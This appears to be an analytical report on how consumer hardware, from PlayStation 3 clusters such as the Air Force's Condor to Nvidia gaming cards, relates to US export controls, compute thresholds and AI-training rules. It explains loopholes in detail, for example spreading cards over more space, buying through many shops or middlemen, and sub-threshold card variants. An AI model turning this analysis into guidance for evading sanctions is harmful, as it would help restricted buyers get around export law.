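The Air Force Research Laboratory in Rome, New York, went further with real consoles than anyone else. It started with a few hundred and opened a much larger cluster, called Condor, in December 2010. The official announcement, *AFRL to hold ribbon cutting for Condor supercomputer* (Littell, 2010), lists 1,760 PlayStation 3 processors and 168 GPUs. *PlayStation 3 supercomputer can read, correct input* (Graham, 2010), published by the Air Force's news service a few weeks later, gives 1,716 consoles, as do the slides of the project's director (Barnell, 2011).

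Condor's advertised speed was 500 trillion FLOP/s. In Barnell's breakdown, the consoles supplied 263 trillion and the servers, most of which had two Nvidia computing cards each, supplied 230 trillion. Almost half the power of the "PlayStation supercomputer" therefore came from its more conventional servers.

The consoles' share is also a theoretical peak, calculated by multiplying 1,716 consoles by the 153 billion FLOP/s that each could reach in single precision. *Early Experiences with Algorithm Optimizations on Clusters of Playstation 3's* reports that programs of interest to the Defense Department sustained 30 to 70 per cent of peak on the laboratory's earlier cluster. This is far better than the Illinois team managed. At the same percentages, Condor's consoles would have delivered roughly 80 to 180 trillion FLOP/s.

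Moss repeats a claim that Condor was the 33rd most powerful supercomputer in the world. The usual ranking uses measured double-precision speed, so a peak single-precision figure cannot support a place on it.

The consoles' limited memory and networking shaped the cluster's design. In slides for a computing conference, Linderman (2010) marks both the console's 256 megabytes of memory and its gigabit network port with the word "only". To work around these limits, the engineers divided the consoles into 78 groups of 22 and gave each group a server with at least 24 gigabytes of memory, about a hundred times as much as one console. *Integration, Development and Performance of the 500 TFLOPS Heterogeneous Cluster (Condor)* (Barnell, Wu and Linderman, 2013) describes a 10-gigabit Ethernet hub and a separate network of 20 gigabits per second. Each console's own connection was still limited to one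 gigabit per second by its port.

The laboratory chose work that suited these limits. The Air & Space Forces Association's *AFRL Unveils Condor Cluster Supercomputer* mentions AI research and the sharpening of radar images. Government Technology's *PlayStation 3 Clusters Providing Low-Cost Supercomputing to Universities* adds the analysis of spy-plane pictures and large amounts of text. Such work is easy to divide because each console can process a different image or page. Because this was real military computing, the Air Force's experience is the best evidence that consoles can be useful to an army.

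Condor cost about $2 million, which Barnell put at 5 to 10 per cent of the price of an equivalent system. At Linderman's price of $300 to $380 each, the consoles would have cost between $515,000 and $650,000, no more than a third of the total. An estimate of the cost of such a cluster based only on the shop price of its consoles would therefore be far too low.

Cooling could be just as expensive. In late 2012, the Air Force wanted its floor space back and offered the consoles to Khanna, who had helped with the project. He took 400. Renovating a laboratory to house them would have cost more than $500,000, over three times what the consoles had cost new, so he put them in a refrigerated shipping container for $30,000.

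### Why the bargain ended

Console makers can sell hardware cheaply because they expect to earn the money back on games. Moss reports that Sony sold the early PlayStation 3 at a significant loss. A laboratory that bought hundreds of consoles and no games got subsidised processors, and Sony could not recover its loss on them through game sales.

This arrangement lasted only as long as Sony allowed it. At first, Sony sold the Linux kit for the PlayStation 2, gave Khanna his first consoles and, according to GamesRadar's *US Air Force builds super-computer out of PS3s*, supplied the Air Force directly with older models. The Air Force wanted those because Sony had already left Linux support out of the newer, slimmer PlayStation 3. Then, in March 2010, Sony announced a software update that removed Linux support from the older consoles too, citing security concerns.

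Existing clusters kept working, since their owners had no need to connect them to Sony's online service and install the update. But new consoles came with the feature disabled, which made it very hard to replace broken machines or start another cluster. Condor opened about eight months after the announcement, using a kind of console that Sony no longer supplied. Sony had removed the feature for its own reasons, without any change in American export rules.

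The PlayStation 2 and 3 clusters with published results all ran Linux with Sony's permission. They were built by universities and government laboratories that could hire specialists, ask Sony for help and discuss their problems in public. A country under sanctions would have had to buy consoles through middlemen and solve the same programming problems without that help. It might still have managed with old consoles that it never updated, particularly for code-breaking or image analysis, but there is no documented case of a government using a console cluster to get around sanctions.

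## What today's limits measure and where consumer hardware falls outside them

Modern consoles score far below the US limits on AI chips. Sony's PlayStation 5 does about 10.3 trillion 32-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 330, while the main limit starts at 4,800. The PlayStation 5 Pro, which has extra circuits for AI image processing, reaches about 2,400, based on Sony's figure of 300 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Only the fastest gaming graphics cards come near the limit, and Nvidia has redesigned several of them to stay under it.

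### The limit on a single chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security first restricted AI chips in October 2022, in a class called 3A090 on its list of controlled goods. The class covered only chips whose peak speed multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The data-exchange condition singled out chips built for large clusters.

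Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card that went on sale the same month, exceeded the first figure. But it exchanges data through a PC's expansion slot at about 64 gigabytes per second in both directions combined, well below the second figure, so a Chinese buyer could import any number of them. Nvidia also used the second condition to keep selling data-centre accelerators to China. It slowed the links on the A100, the leading AI chip before the H100, from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold this version as the A800.

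In October 2023 the bureau dropped the interconnect condition, which brought the A800 under the controls and put a gaming card, the RTX 4090, over the limit.

The score since then has been TPP, which equals 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is how many trillion multiply-accumulate steps a chip can do per second. The formula includes a 2 because each step is two operations: multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. Including bit length puts chips that work with numbers of different lengths on one scale. A chip that does 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 8,000, and so does one that does 500 trillion 16-bit operations. The speeds come from the manufacturer's own performance claims, as National Law Review notes.

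The bureau added a second measure, performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a manufacturer could divide a powerful accelerator into several small chips that each had a TPP under 4,800. An H100 has an area of 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4.

The two measures combine as follows for exports to China.

| Market the chip is for | TPP | Performance density | Licence needed? |
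|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 4,800 or more | Any | Yes |
| Data centres | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Yes |
| Data centres | 2,400 to 4,800 | 1.6 to 5.92 | Yes, unless the licence exception applies |
| Data centres | 1,600 to 4,800 | 3.2 to 5.92 | Yes, unless the licence exception applies |
| Other uses | 4,800 or more | Any | Yes, unless the licence exception applies |
| Other uses | Below 4,800 | Any | No |

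The last row shows the main way consumer hardware falls outside the limits. A gaming chip that scores 4,799 needs no licence under this class, no matter how small and efficient it is.

### How Nvidia fitted gaming cards under 4,800

Nvidia's advertised AI speeds are twice the speeds used in the US formula. The advertised speeds assume sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the numbers in a calculation because they are zeros, while the formula uses the speed without this shortcut. Nvidia advertises 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the RTX 4090. Half of that is 660.5 trillion, and multiplying by 8 gives a TPP of 5,284.

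The same calculation gives these scores for the H100 and four gaming cards. The densities use silicon areas of about 609 square millimetres for the two 4090 models and 750 for the two 5090 models.

| Product | Advertised speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3,958 | 8 | 15,832 | 19.4 |
| RTX 4090 | 1,321 | 8 | 5,284 | 8.7 |
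| RTX 4090D | 1,177 | 8 | 4,708 | 7.7 |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 4 | 6,704 | 8.9 |
| RTX 5090D | 2,375 | 4 | 4,750 | 6.3 |

Nvidia made the two "D" cards for the Chinese market, and they score 98 and 99 per cent of the limit. For the 4090D, it reduced the number of processing cores from 16,384 to 14,592, which slowed games as well as AI work. The 5090D keeps all 21,760 cores of the original but does AI arithmetic 29 per cent more slowly, so gamers lose little. By rated performance, a buyer needs between three and four 5090Ds to match one H100. The next model down, the RTX 5080, scores about 3,600 and needed no such changes.

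Both D cards have a density above 5.92. If Nvidia sold the same chips for data centres, they would need a licence, because the limit for chips that dense is a TPP of 1,600. The chip limit doesn't apply to the cards only because both conditions hold: their TPP is under 4,800, and Nvidia has not "designed or marketed" them for data centres.

The second condition can restrict a slower card while leaving a faster one unrestricted. Nvidia's L4, a small data-centre card, scores about 1,940 and has a density of about 6.6, so it needs a licence. The RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card built on the same silicon design, scores about 2,560 but does not need one, even if the buyer plans to use it for AI.

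The phrase "designed or marketed" refers to what the manufacturer does. A customer who installs ten thousand gaming cards in a data centre does not change how the maker designed or advertised them. Separate rules may still require the exporter to refuse a sale if it knows that the buyer is military or plans another forbidden use.

The bureau is less trusting with chips that factories make for outside designers. It presumes that certain advanced chips are data-centre products over the limit until the factory or designer shows otherwise. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that in November 2026 the bureau made this presumption harder to rebut for designers in China and several other countries. The presumption stops a Chinese company from ordering an AI chip from a foreign factory and calling it a gaming chip, but it does little about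 real gaming cards that end up in data centres.

The licence exception, called Notified Advanced Computing, covers gaming cards that score 4,800 or more, such as the RTX 4090 and 5090. The exporter must notify the bureau at least 25 days before shipping to China, and the bureau can refuse. Nvidia could have tried to sell the full versions this way, but it designed slower ones instead. This suggests it did not expect to get permission, or could not rely on getting it enough to plan a product around it.

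### Limits on memory speed

How well a chip runs a finished AI model often depends more on how fast it can read its memory than on its arithmetic speed. Nvidia took advantage of this with the H20, a data-centre accelerator for China. It scored only about 2,400 for arithmetic speed but could read 4,000 gigabytes per second from memory, more than the H100.

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it would need a licence to export to China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. Such letters let the government impose a requirement on one company without publishing a rule. Reuters reported later that year that the cut-off for memory bandwidth was 1,400 gigabytes per second.

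The RTX 5090D, with a memory bandwidth of 1,792 gigabytes per second, would exceed this figure. In August 2025 Nvidia replaced the card with the 5090D V2, which has the same advertised AI speed but 24 gigabytes of memory instead of 32 and a bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second, 4 per cent below the reported limit. The small margin is good circumstantial evidence that Nvidia designed the new card around the limit, though the letter is not public and Nvidia may have had other reasons too.

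The RTX Pro 5500, the workstation card that Chinese companies reportedly bought in large numbers, is harder to classify. It has as many cores as the RTX 5090, and at the 5090's speed its TPP would be about 6,700. If the card is "compliant" because its TPP is under 4,800, Nvidia must have slowed its AI arithmetic as it did with the 5090D. The card would also have to read its memory at less than 1,400 gigabytes per second to meet the reported limit. Its 84 gigabytes of memory don't affect whether it meets these limits, because neither TPP nor memory bandwidth depends on memory capacity.

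One published rule does limit memory speed, but it uses the limit to decide which chips get a more lenient export review. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to ship certain chips to China and Macau, and told them to judge each application on its merits. Chips qualify if their TPP is below 21,000 and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The Bureau named Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. The MI325X has a TPP of 20,919, so the TPP limit fits it about as closely as the 2002 limit on computers fitted the 32-processor Itanium server.

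The RTX 5090 falls well below both boundaries. This does not exempt it from export controls, because the rule changes only how officials decide on applications that meet its conditions.

### Machines with many cards, and "supercomputers"

A computer with eight RTX 5090Ds has a combined TPP of 38,000, more than that of two H100s. The US class for computers with AI chips, 4A090, covers a computer only if at least one of its chips exceeds the limit for chips, so it doesn't cover this one. The older limit in weighted teraflops still applies to whole computers, but it depends on 64-bit arithmetic, at which gaming cards are slow.

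A less familiar US rule can apply to cards that the chip limit permits. In October 2022, alongside that limit, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports for any "supercomputer" in China. It defined a supercomputer as a system that can do at least 100 quadrillion 64-bit operations per second, or 200 quadrillion 32-bit operations per second, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres, the size of a large hall). The restriction covers common classes of chips and computers as well as AI chips.

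Relatively few gaming cards are needed to reach the 32-bit threshold, because games rely on 32-bit arithmetic. An RTX 5090D does about 105 trillion 32-bit operations per second, so about 1,900 of them would reach it, compared with nearly 3,000 H100s at 67 trillion each. An exporter that knew a Chinese customer wanted 2,000 gaming cards for one machine in one hall would probably need a licence, even though it could otherwise ship the cards freely.

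This is the closest that current US rules come to counting consumer hardware in bulk, but the exporter has to know about the supercomputer, and a wholesaler who supplies shops usually doesn't know where each card goes. The definition of a supercomputer also depends on physical volume, so an owner who spreads the same cards over a larger space or several buildings can fall outside it.

### The data-centre rule of November 2026

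According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the new rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions by renting chips abroad. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows that controlled goods are going to a data centre that gives or will give companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. The rule applies to companies based in China, Russia, Iran, 19 other countries and Macau, and to their foreign subsidiaries. The new threshold is less than half the 26.9 million TPP a year that the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let a customer import without a licence, though the new threshold measures access instead of shipments.

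The threshold applies to the computing power available to restricted customers, which can be much less than a data centre's total. A data centre with 5,000 H100s could rent 700 of them to Chinese companies and stay just below the threshold, at 11.1 million. Because the rule adds "linked data centres" together, Morrison Foerster suggests that operators with several sites consider separating the computers that serve restricted customers from the rest.

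Whether gaming cards count depends first on their classification. The rule covers 3A090 chips (except a subclass for memory), computers that contain them, and related goods, such as encryption products that use the same chips.

The RTX 5090 scores over 4,800, so it falls under 3A090. The exception for gaming cards can remove the need for a licence, but the card stays in that class. Licence exceptions are unavailable under the new data-centre control unless the bureau provides otherwise (commentary in National Law Review, 2026). 5090s therefore count towards the threshold, and a data centre abroad would need only 1,790 of them to exceed it. Building the cards into a foreign-made PC would not change this, because the controlled part stays controlled inside the finished product.

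The RTX 5090D has a TPP under 4,800 and is outside 3A090. 2,527 of these cards add up to more than 12 million TPP, but a supplier could send 25,000 of them to a data centre in Malaysia without a licence under this rule, because they are not controlled goods.

The limit is harder to apply when a data centre mixes controlled and permitted chips. Suppose a data centre rents 700 H100s to a Chinese company and then adds 200 RTX 5090Ds. If every chip counts, the total rises to about 12.03 million and the operator needs a licence. If only controlled chips count, the total stays at 11.1 million.

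The commentaries describe the sum differently. According to National Law Review's first article, the sum includes all the chips in a group. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) refers more narrowly to "advanced chips and listed equipment". In the rule's introduction, the Bureau of Industry and Security also explains the control in terms of access to advanced semiconductors.

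The Bureau of Industry and Security's earlier rules do not quite settle whether permitted gaming cards count toward the total in a mixed hall. A provision on trusted data-centre operators, part of the AI Diffusion Rule, counted only chips that met or exceeded the main 3A090 limit. Under the bureau's instructions for licence applications, exporters add up the TPP of every chip in the goods they want to ship, but those goods already need a licence. The narrower reading is more likely, so the gaming cards probably do not count. An operator close to the threshold would still be wise to ask the bureau.

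The bureau also claims that an older control covers some of the same rentals. Since 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send controlled hardware anywhere "for an entity" based in a restricted country. Holland & Knight report that the bureau now argues this requirement always covered hardware sent to data centres where such a company uses more than half of the computing power. Because this test depends on the customer's share, it could cover a data centre far below 12 million TPP. But it too applies only to controlled hardware, so it doesn't cover the 5090D.

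The rule also doesn't apply to data centres inside the United States, and it exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems if the exporter reports the arrangement. Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale points out that the bureau used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that the bureau had supported a bill, which Congress has not passed, to give it authority over remote access.

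The rule is stricter about what suppliers must find out. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the exporter must presume that a licence is needed unless it can resolve the doubt. A data centre that switches to restricted customers after delivery also needs permission. These duties could expose a data centre full of RTX 5090s whose purchase would once have looked like an ordinary sale, but they don't apply to sellers of permitted cards.

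The same rule added a licence requirement for shipments of controlled chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, however the chips will be used. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) counts about 45 countries now subject to such requirements. Buyers based in the United States are exempt in the five new countries if their suppliers report the shipments. This requirement also depends on the chip's classification, so it can affect the RTX 5090 but not the D versions.

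### Limits on particular buyers

Governments can also restrict sales by buyer, sometimes regardless of a chip's score. The US Entity List names foreign companies to which exporters may not send certain goods without a licence. For many of these companies, the requirement covers everything subject to US export law, including ordinary graphics cards, so the rules as written leave no gap for consumer hardware.

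The bureau can also write a narrower entry. In November 2026 it added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company, and six affiliated companies because of concerns that advanced AI accelerators were reaching China. Shilov (2026) reports in *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* that the companies may still be able to buy weaker chips. Even a complete ban on sales to one company is hard to enforce for goods that its employees or a middleman could buy in a shop.

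### Clusters under Executive Order 14110

President Biden's order, since revoked, was the main US attempt to set a limit on clusters whatever class of chip they used. Its reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second applied only to machines at one site connected by links of more than 100 gigabits per second. Indirect links through other machines also counted.

The order did not specify the bit length of an operation, so a company reporting under it would have needed to know which kind of arithmetic to use. An RTX 5090 is fastest with 4-bit numbers, at 1,676 trillion operations per second, and about 60,000 cards would reach the threshold at that speed. At 16 bits, it would take about four times as many, or 239,000. TPP avoids this problem by multiplying speed by bit length.

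For consumer hardware, though, network speed mattered more. Even a million gaming PCs in one building would not have met the definition, because their network ports usually run at 1 to 10 gigabits per second. An owner could have installed faster network cards, but would then have had to report the cluster once it was large enough.

The condition was sensible if the aim was to find machines suited to training the largest models, because slow links make such training much harder. But it also left out large groups of machines that could do work needing little communication between machines, such as answering many users' questions. A company that built such a group avoided a reporting requirement rather than a ban, and the requirement applied only to those within US jurisdiction.

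### Limits on training runs

Limits on training runs apply regardless of the type of hardware. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has capabilities that could pose risks across society. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for such risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

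California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers models that take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, counting both the original training and later adjustments. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks.

The United States also briefly had an export control based on the amount of computation used in training. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025) describes how the AI Diffusion Rule would have required a licence to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The bureau never enforced the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

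By its score, an RTX 5090D can do at most about 297 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A developer running these permitted cards at 30 per cent utilisation for 90 days would need about 14,400 of them to reach the EU threshold and about 144,000 to reach the Californian one. Sustaining that utilisation across so many gaming cards on a single task would be difficult, and at lower utilisation the developer would need more cards or more time.

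A Chinese company that trained such a model on gaming cards and offered it in the EU would have the same duties as one that used H100s. If the company never offered the model there, the EU law would generally not apply.

Consumer hardware can change the chance that a training run is discovered. The European Commission's guidelines of 2025 describe two ways for a developer to estimate the total computation used in training. One is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the length of the run. The other is based on the model itself. For common designs, the total is roughly 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) × the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the EU threshold.

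An outsider can use the second method without knowing anything about the hardware if the developer publishes both numbers. If the developer keeps them secret, officials have to look for other evidence, such as orders for accelerators or a data centre's electricity use. Buying gaming cards from many shops would make the purchases harder to trace, but it would not hide the electricity use if the developer ran all the cards in one place.

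## How gaming cards differ from data-centre accelerators

The US export formula counts only arithmetic speed, and the RTX 5090's score is about 42 per cent of the H100's. AI developers also care how much data a card can hold, how fast it reads that data and how fast it passes results to other cards. The gap between gaming cards and data-centre accelerators varies a good deal across these features.

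### Five devices side by side

The speeds in this table are dense, meaning without the sparsity shortcut. Link speeds count traffic in both directions.

| | RTX 5090 | RTX Pro 5500 | H100 | H200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | Gaming | Workstation | Data centre | Data centre | Data centre |
| Dense 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 838 | Not published | 1,979 | 1,979 | About 5,000 |
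| Dense 4-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | 1,676 | Not published | No 4-bit mode | No 4-bit mode | 15,000 |
| Memory (gigabytes) | 32 | 84 | 80 | 141 | 288 |
| Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | 1,792 | 1,398 | 3,350 | 4,800 | 8,000 |
| Chip-to-chip link (gigabytes per second) | 128, expansion slot | 128, expansion slot | 900, NVLink | 900, NVLink | 1,800, NVLink |
| Maximum power (watts) | 575 | 600 | 700 | 700 | 1,100 to 1,400 |
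| Price | $1,999 at launch | About $11,400 in Chinese bulk orders | $25,000 to $40,000 | Over $112,000 in China | About $75,000 |

The RTX 5090's speeds come from Nvidia's technical description of its gaming chips, and the B300's main figures come from slides that Nvidia (2025) presented at a chip conference. The RTX Pro 5500's memory and power figures come from Nvidia's product page, as reported in *NVIDIA's Beastly RTX Pro 5500 Blackwell Packs 84GB GDDR7* (Lilly, 2026).

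Nvidia publishes no list prices for accelerators, so the accelerator prices in the table are rough. The H100 price is a range of analysts' estimates from 2024. Downing reports that a server with eight H200s cost over $900,000 in China in late 2026, about three times as much as a year before, and that a B300 "rack" sold for about $600,000 elsewhere. The table assumes that this rack holds eight chips, the usual number in one server. Accelerator prices derived from server prices include a share of the cost of the server's other parts.

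Nobody outside Nvidia and its customers seems to know how fast the RTX Pro 5500 does AI arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Gaming takes a backseat as Nvidia overhauls the RTX 5090* predicts that it will perform about as well as the RTX 5090, because the two have the same number of cores. Reuters saw product specifications that put it closer to the RTX Pro 6000D, an earlier card for China, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. The Reuters account is more plausible, since a card as fast as the 5090 at AI work would exceed the export limit.

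### Arithmetic speed

Running an AI model mostly means multiplying large tables of numbers. Nvidia's chips do this in tensor cores, circuits that carry out many multiply-and-add steps at once. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that the first version multiplied two four-by-four tables and added a third, doing 64 of these steps per tick of the chip's clock. Later versions handle bigger tables.

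Gaming cards have tensor cores too, but the number of cores is a poor guide to performance. The RTX 5090 has 680. The full B300 design has 640, which Nvidia counts as the same generation, yet it does about nine times as much 4-bit arithmetic.

Comparing one chip's sparse speed with another's dense speed causes a similar mistake. The sparsity shortcut works only if at least two of every four numbers in a table are zero, and most models don't meet this condition unless their developers prepare them for it. Nvidia's *GeForce RTX 5090* product page lists a sparse speed of 3,352 trillion operations per second. Comparing that figure with the B300's dense speed would make the gap look like a factor of 4.5 instead of nine.

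AI developers like numbers stored in fewer bits because they take up less memory and let the same chip do more operations. A trained model still works well with them. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) cites a test in which shortening the numbers in Meta's Llama-3-8B from 16 to 8 bits changed a standard measure of how well it predicts text by about 0.02 per cent.

Developers usually train models by multiplying 16-bit numbers and adding the results into a 32-bit running total, so that small corrections are not lost to rounding. Using 32-bit totals halves the RTX 5090's speed, from 419 to 209.5 trillion operations per second, while the H100's figure of 990 trillion already assumes them. One H100 therefore equals about 4.7 RTX 5090s in the arithmetic normally used for training, compared with about 2.4 in peak 8-bit arithmetic.

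### Memory

A card can run a model by itself only if the model fits in the card's memory. Tom's Hardware's *Exploring the RTX Pro 6000D, Nvidia's China-only GPU* uses the example of a model with 70 billion parameters, which needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter. An H200 could just hold the parameters but would have almost no room for the data the model stores for each conversation. At 8 bits per parameter, the model takes up 70 gigabytes, which fits on one H100 or RTX Pro 5500 but requires three RTX 5090s.

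Memory bandwidth limits how fast a language model can generate text. The model produces one token at a time, and the chip has to read all the parameters from memory for each one. An H100 reads 3,350 gigabytes per second, so it can read a 70-gigabyte model about 48 times a second and generate at most 48 tokens per second. The limit is 69 tokens per second for an H200 and 114 for a B300. It is only 20 for an RTX Pro 5500, although that card has slightly more memory than the H100. Three RTX 5090s that each held a third of the model and took turns would manage about 26. They could go faster by reading at the same time, but would then have to exchange results constantly.

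These are upper limits for one user. With many users, a chip can read the parameters once and use them to write a token for each user, which uses more of its arithmetic capacity. But every conversation needs space for its notes, so memory size also limits the number of users. Some newer models, called mixtures of experts, use only part of their parameters for each token. The chip then reads fewer parameters per token, but all of them still have to be kept in memory.

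A chip reading a user's question, a step engineers call prefill, can process many tokens in one pass through the parameters. Prefill therefore depends more on arithmetic speed and less on bandwidth, which suits gaming and workstation cards. Downing reports that the export-compliant cards are mostly useful for simpler work such as prefill, and the Reuters sources likewise said that Chinese companies want the RTX Pro 5500 mainly for inference.

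Training takes far more memory than running a finished model. Besides the parameters, the cards must store the corrections to them and a record of earlier corrections. A common method takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1,120 gigabytes for the 70-billion-parameter model, not counting the training text being processed. Holding that much would take four B300s or 35 RTX 5090s. Gupta and colleagues call memory size the most significant limit on training large models. Software can split the model over many cards, but the cards then spend time exchanging data.

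Accelerators and gaming cards use different types of memory, and a buyer cannot change the type with software. Accelerators have high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacks of memory chips beside the processor with a very wide connection to it. The B300 has eight of these stacks. Gaming cards use graphics memory, which is cheaper and slower. Nvidia has put high-bandwidth memory in data-centre chips since 2016, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues, while its desktop and workstation cards still use graphics memory.

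### The link to other cards

The gap is widest in how fast the chips exchange data with each other. An RTX 5090 does this through the computer's expansion slot, at up to 128 gigabytes per second. The B300's dedicated link, NVLink, carries 14 times as much, and Nvidia sells racks in which 72 of these chips work as one group. NVLink needs its own circuits and connectors, which Nvidia left off the RTX 4090 and 5090, though the RTX 3090 of 2020 had a slower version of NVLink.

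A missing link between cards does not affect a model small enough to fit on one card, but it matters once several cards have to share each step of a calculation. Tom's Hardware notes that Nvidia advises customers in its documentation to share work this way only among chips connected by NVLink.

### Precision and memory errors

Simulations of nuclear explosions, like the scientific work on the PlayStation clusters, often need 64-bit numbers to keep rounding errors small. A 32-bit number holds about seven decimal digits, so adding 1 to a 32-bit total of 100 million leaves it unchanged. A 64-bit number holds about 16 digits, which avoids the problem in most cases.

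The RTX 5090 does about 1.6 trillion 64-bit operations per second, which is 1/64 of its 32-bit rate. An H100 does 34 trillion, and up to 67 trillion in its tensor cores. The difference is physical, as the gaming chip has only two 64-bit units in each block of 128 ordinary cores. Nvidia says it includes them only so that programs with 64-bit code will run.

A newer AI chip isn't necessarily better for 64-bit calculations. The B300 does only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations per second, fewer than the RTX 5090 gaming card. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe 64-bit units as a lower priority for Nvidia, which now uses the space on its chips for AI arithmetic. For a calculation that needs 64-bit precision throughout, a weapons laboratory would gain more from an older H100 than from a B300. It could also run some steps in 32-bit arithmetic, where the RTX 5090 is faster than the H100, or use software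 that emulates 64-bit arithmetic with several lower-precision operations. Both methods take skilled programmers, and neither suits every simulation.

Radiation or an electrical fault occasionally flips a stored bit from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. Error-correcting memory stores extra bits that let the card detect the change and usually repair it. If each card had one such error a year, a cluster of 10,000 cards would average more than one an hour.

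HotHardware's *NVIDIA RTX Pro 5000 Blackwell GPU With 72GB VRAM Upgrade* lists error correction among the features that set workstation cards apart from gaming cards. The distinction is less clear in practice because Nvidia has let owners of some top gaming cards, including the RTX 4090, switch on a form of it. In a weapons simulation, one wrong value can spread through all the later steps and produce a wrong result that looks reasonable. When an AI model answers questions, an error more often produces a slightly odd word or has no effect, though a badly placed error can still ruin a training run.

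### Limits that Nvidia chooses to set

Other differences come from commercial or legal decisions. The think tank IAPS points out that Nvidia has a reason to make gaming cards worse at large AI jobs, because companies will then buy its more expensive products. Export rules give it a second reason.

The RTX 5090D shows that Nvidia can slow AI arithmetic without removing any cores. The 5090 does this arithmetic at half speed when it keeps totals in 32-bit precision, which may be a restriction of the same kind. IAPS says that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some gaming cards, but does not name the 5090 in its summary.

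Memory size is also partly a choice. The RTX Pro 5500 and the RTX 5090 use the same chip with 170 of its 192 processing blocks switched on, according to TechRadar's *The RTX PRO 5500 runs the exact same GB202 configuration*. Nvidia gave the workstation card 84 gigabytes by fitting 28 memory modules across both sides of the board. It also runs those modules below their standard speed, which Tom's Hardware suggests was done to reduce heat or protect sales of more expensive cards. It seems at least as likely that Nvidia wanted to stay under the bandwidth limit of 1,400 gigabytes per second that the US government reportedly set, since the card reaches 1,398.

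Nvidia sells close relatives of its gaming cards for data centres. Its datasheet for one of them, the RTX Pro 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, lists 96 gigabytes of graphics memory. A card can therefore be useful in a data centre even if it uses graphics memory and lacks NVLink.

The most important software limit is on direct transfer between cards. Without direct transfer, data must travel from one card to the computer's main memory and then to the next card. Gupta and colleagues found that gaming cards are physically capable of direct transfer inside a computer, but Nvidia's driver (the software that operates the card) disables it. In 2024 Tiny Corp, an American start-up, released a modified driver that lifted this limit on the RTX 4090. Data still has to pass through the expansion slot, so transfers remain slower than over NVLink.

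Nvidia also reserves direct transfer between separate computers for its data-centre products. Gupta and colleagues used this restriction to investigate which chips Tencent had used to train its Hunyuan-Large model. The published training code switched the feature on, which suggested data-centre chips, and Tencent named the H20 in its description of the model. Tencent, a large Chinese developer, had trained the model on accelerators even though it could have bought gaming cards.

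The driver licence forbids the use of gaming cards in data centres, but it has no effect on how the cards work there. A company that breaks the licence could lose warranty cover and technical help, and Nvidia could sue it. These risks may deter a large cloud provider that depends on good relations with Nvidia. A buyer who already uses middlemen has much less to lose, so the licence does little to stop determined evasion.

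### Price and performance

IAPS estimated that high-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre GPUs and are about three to six times more cost-effective in theoretical performance. The gap is similar for newer products. At its launch price, the RTX 5090 costs about $1.20 for each trillion 4-bit operations per second, while the B300 costs about $5, a little over four times as much.

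Nine RTX 5090s together have the same 4-bit speed as one B300, the same 288 gigabytes of memory and twice the memory bandwidth. They cost $18,000 at launch prices, compared with about $75,000 for the B300. But their memory is split into nine pools of 32 gigabytes, joined by slow links, so a model that needs 100 gigabytes does not fit on any single card.

The gaming cards also cost more to run. Nine of them draw up to 5,175 watts, about four times as much as the B300. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, three years of continuous use would cost about $13,600 in electricity, compared with at most $3,700 for the B300. If each card needs its own $1,000 computer, the total for cards, computers and electricity is about $40,600, roughly half the cost of buying and running the B300. This leaves out cooling, floor space, networking, repairs and the computers' own power use.

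TechRadar reported in late 2026 that buyers could not find an RTX 5090 anywhere near its launch price of $1,999. Tom's Hardware gave $3,500 as a low grey-market price in China in 2025. At $3,500 a card, the nine-card system would cost about $54,000, and its advantage over the B300 would fall to about one and a half times. Any loss from linking the cards would reduce that advantage further.

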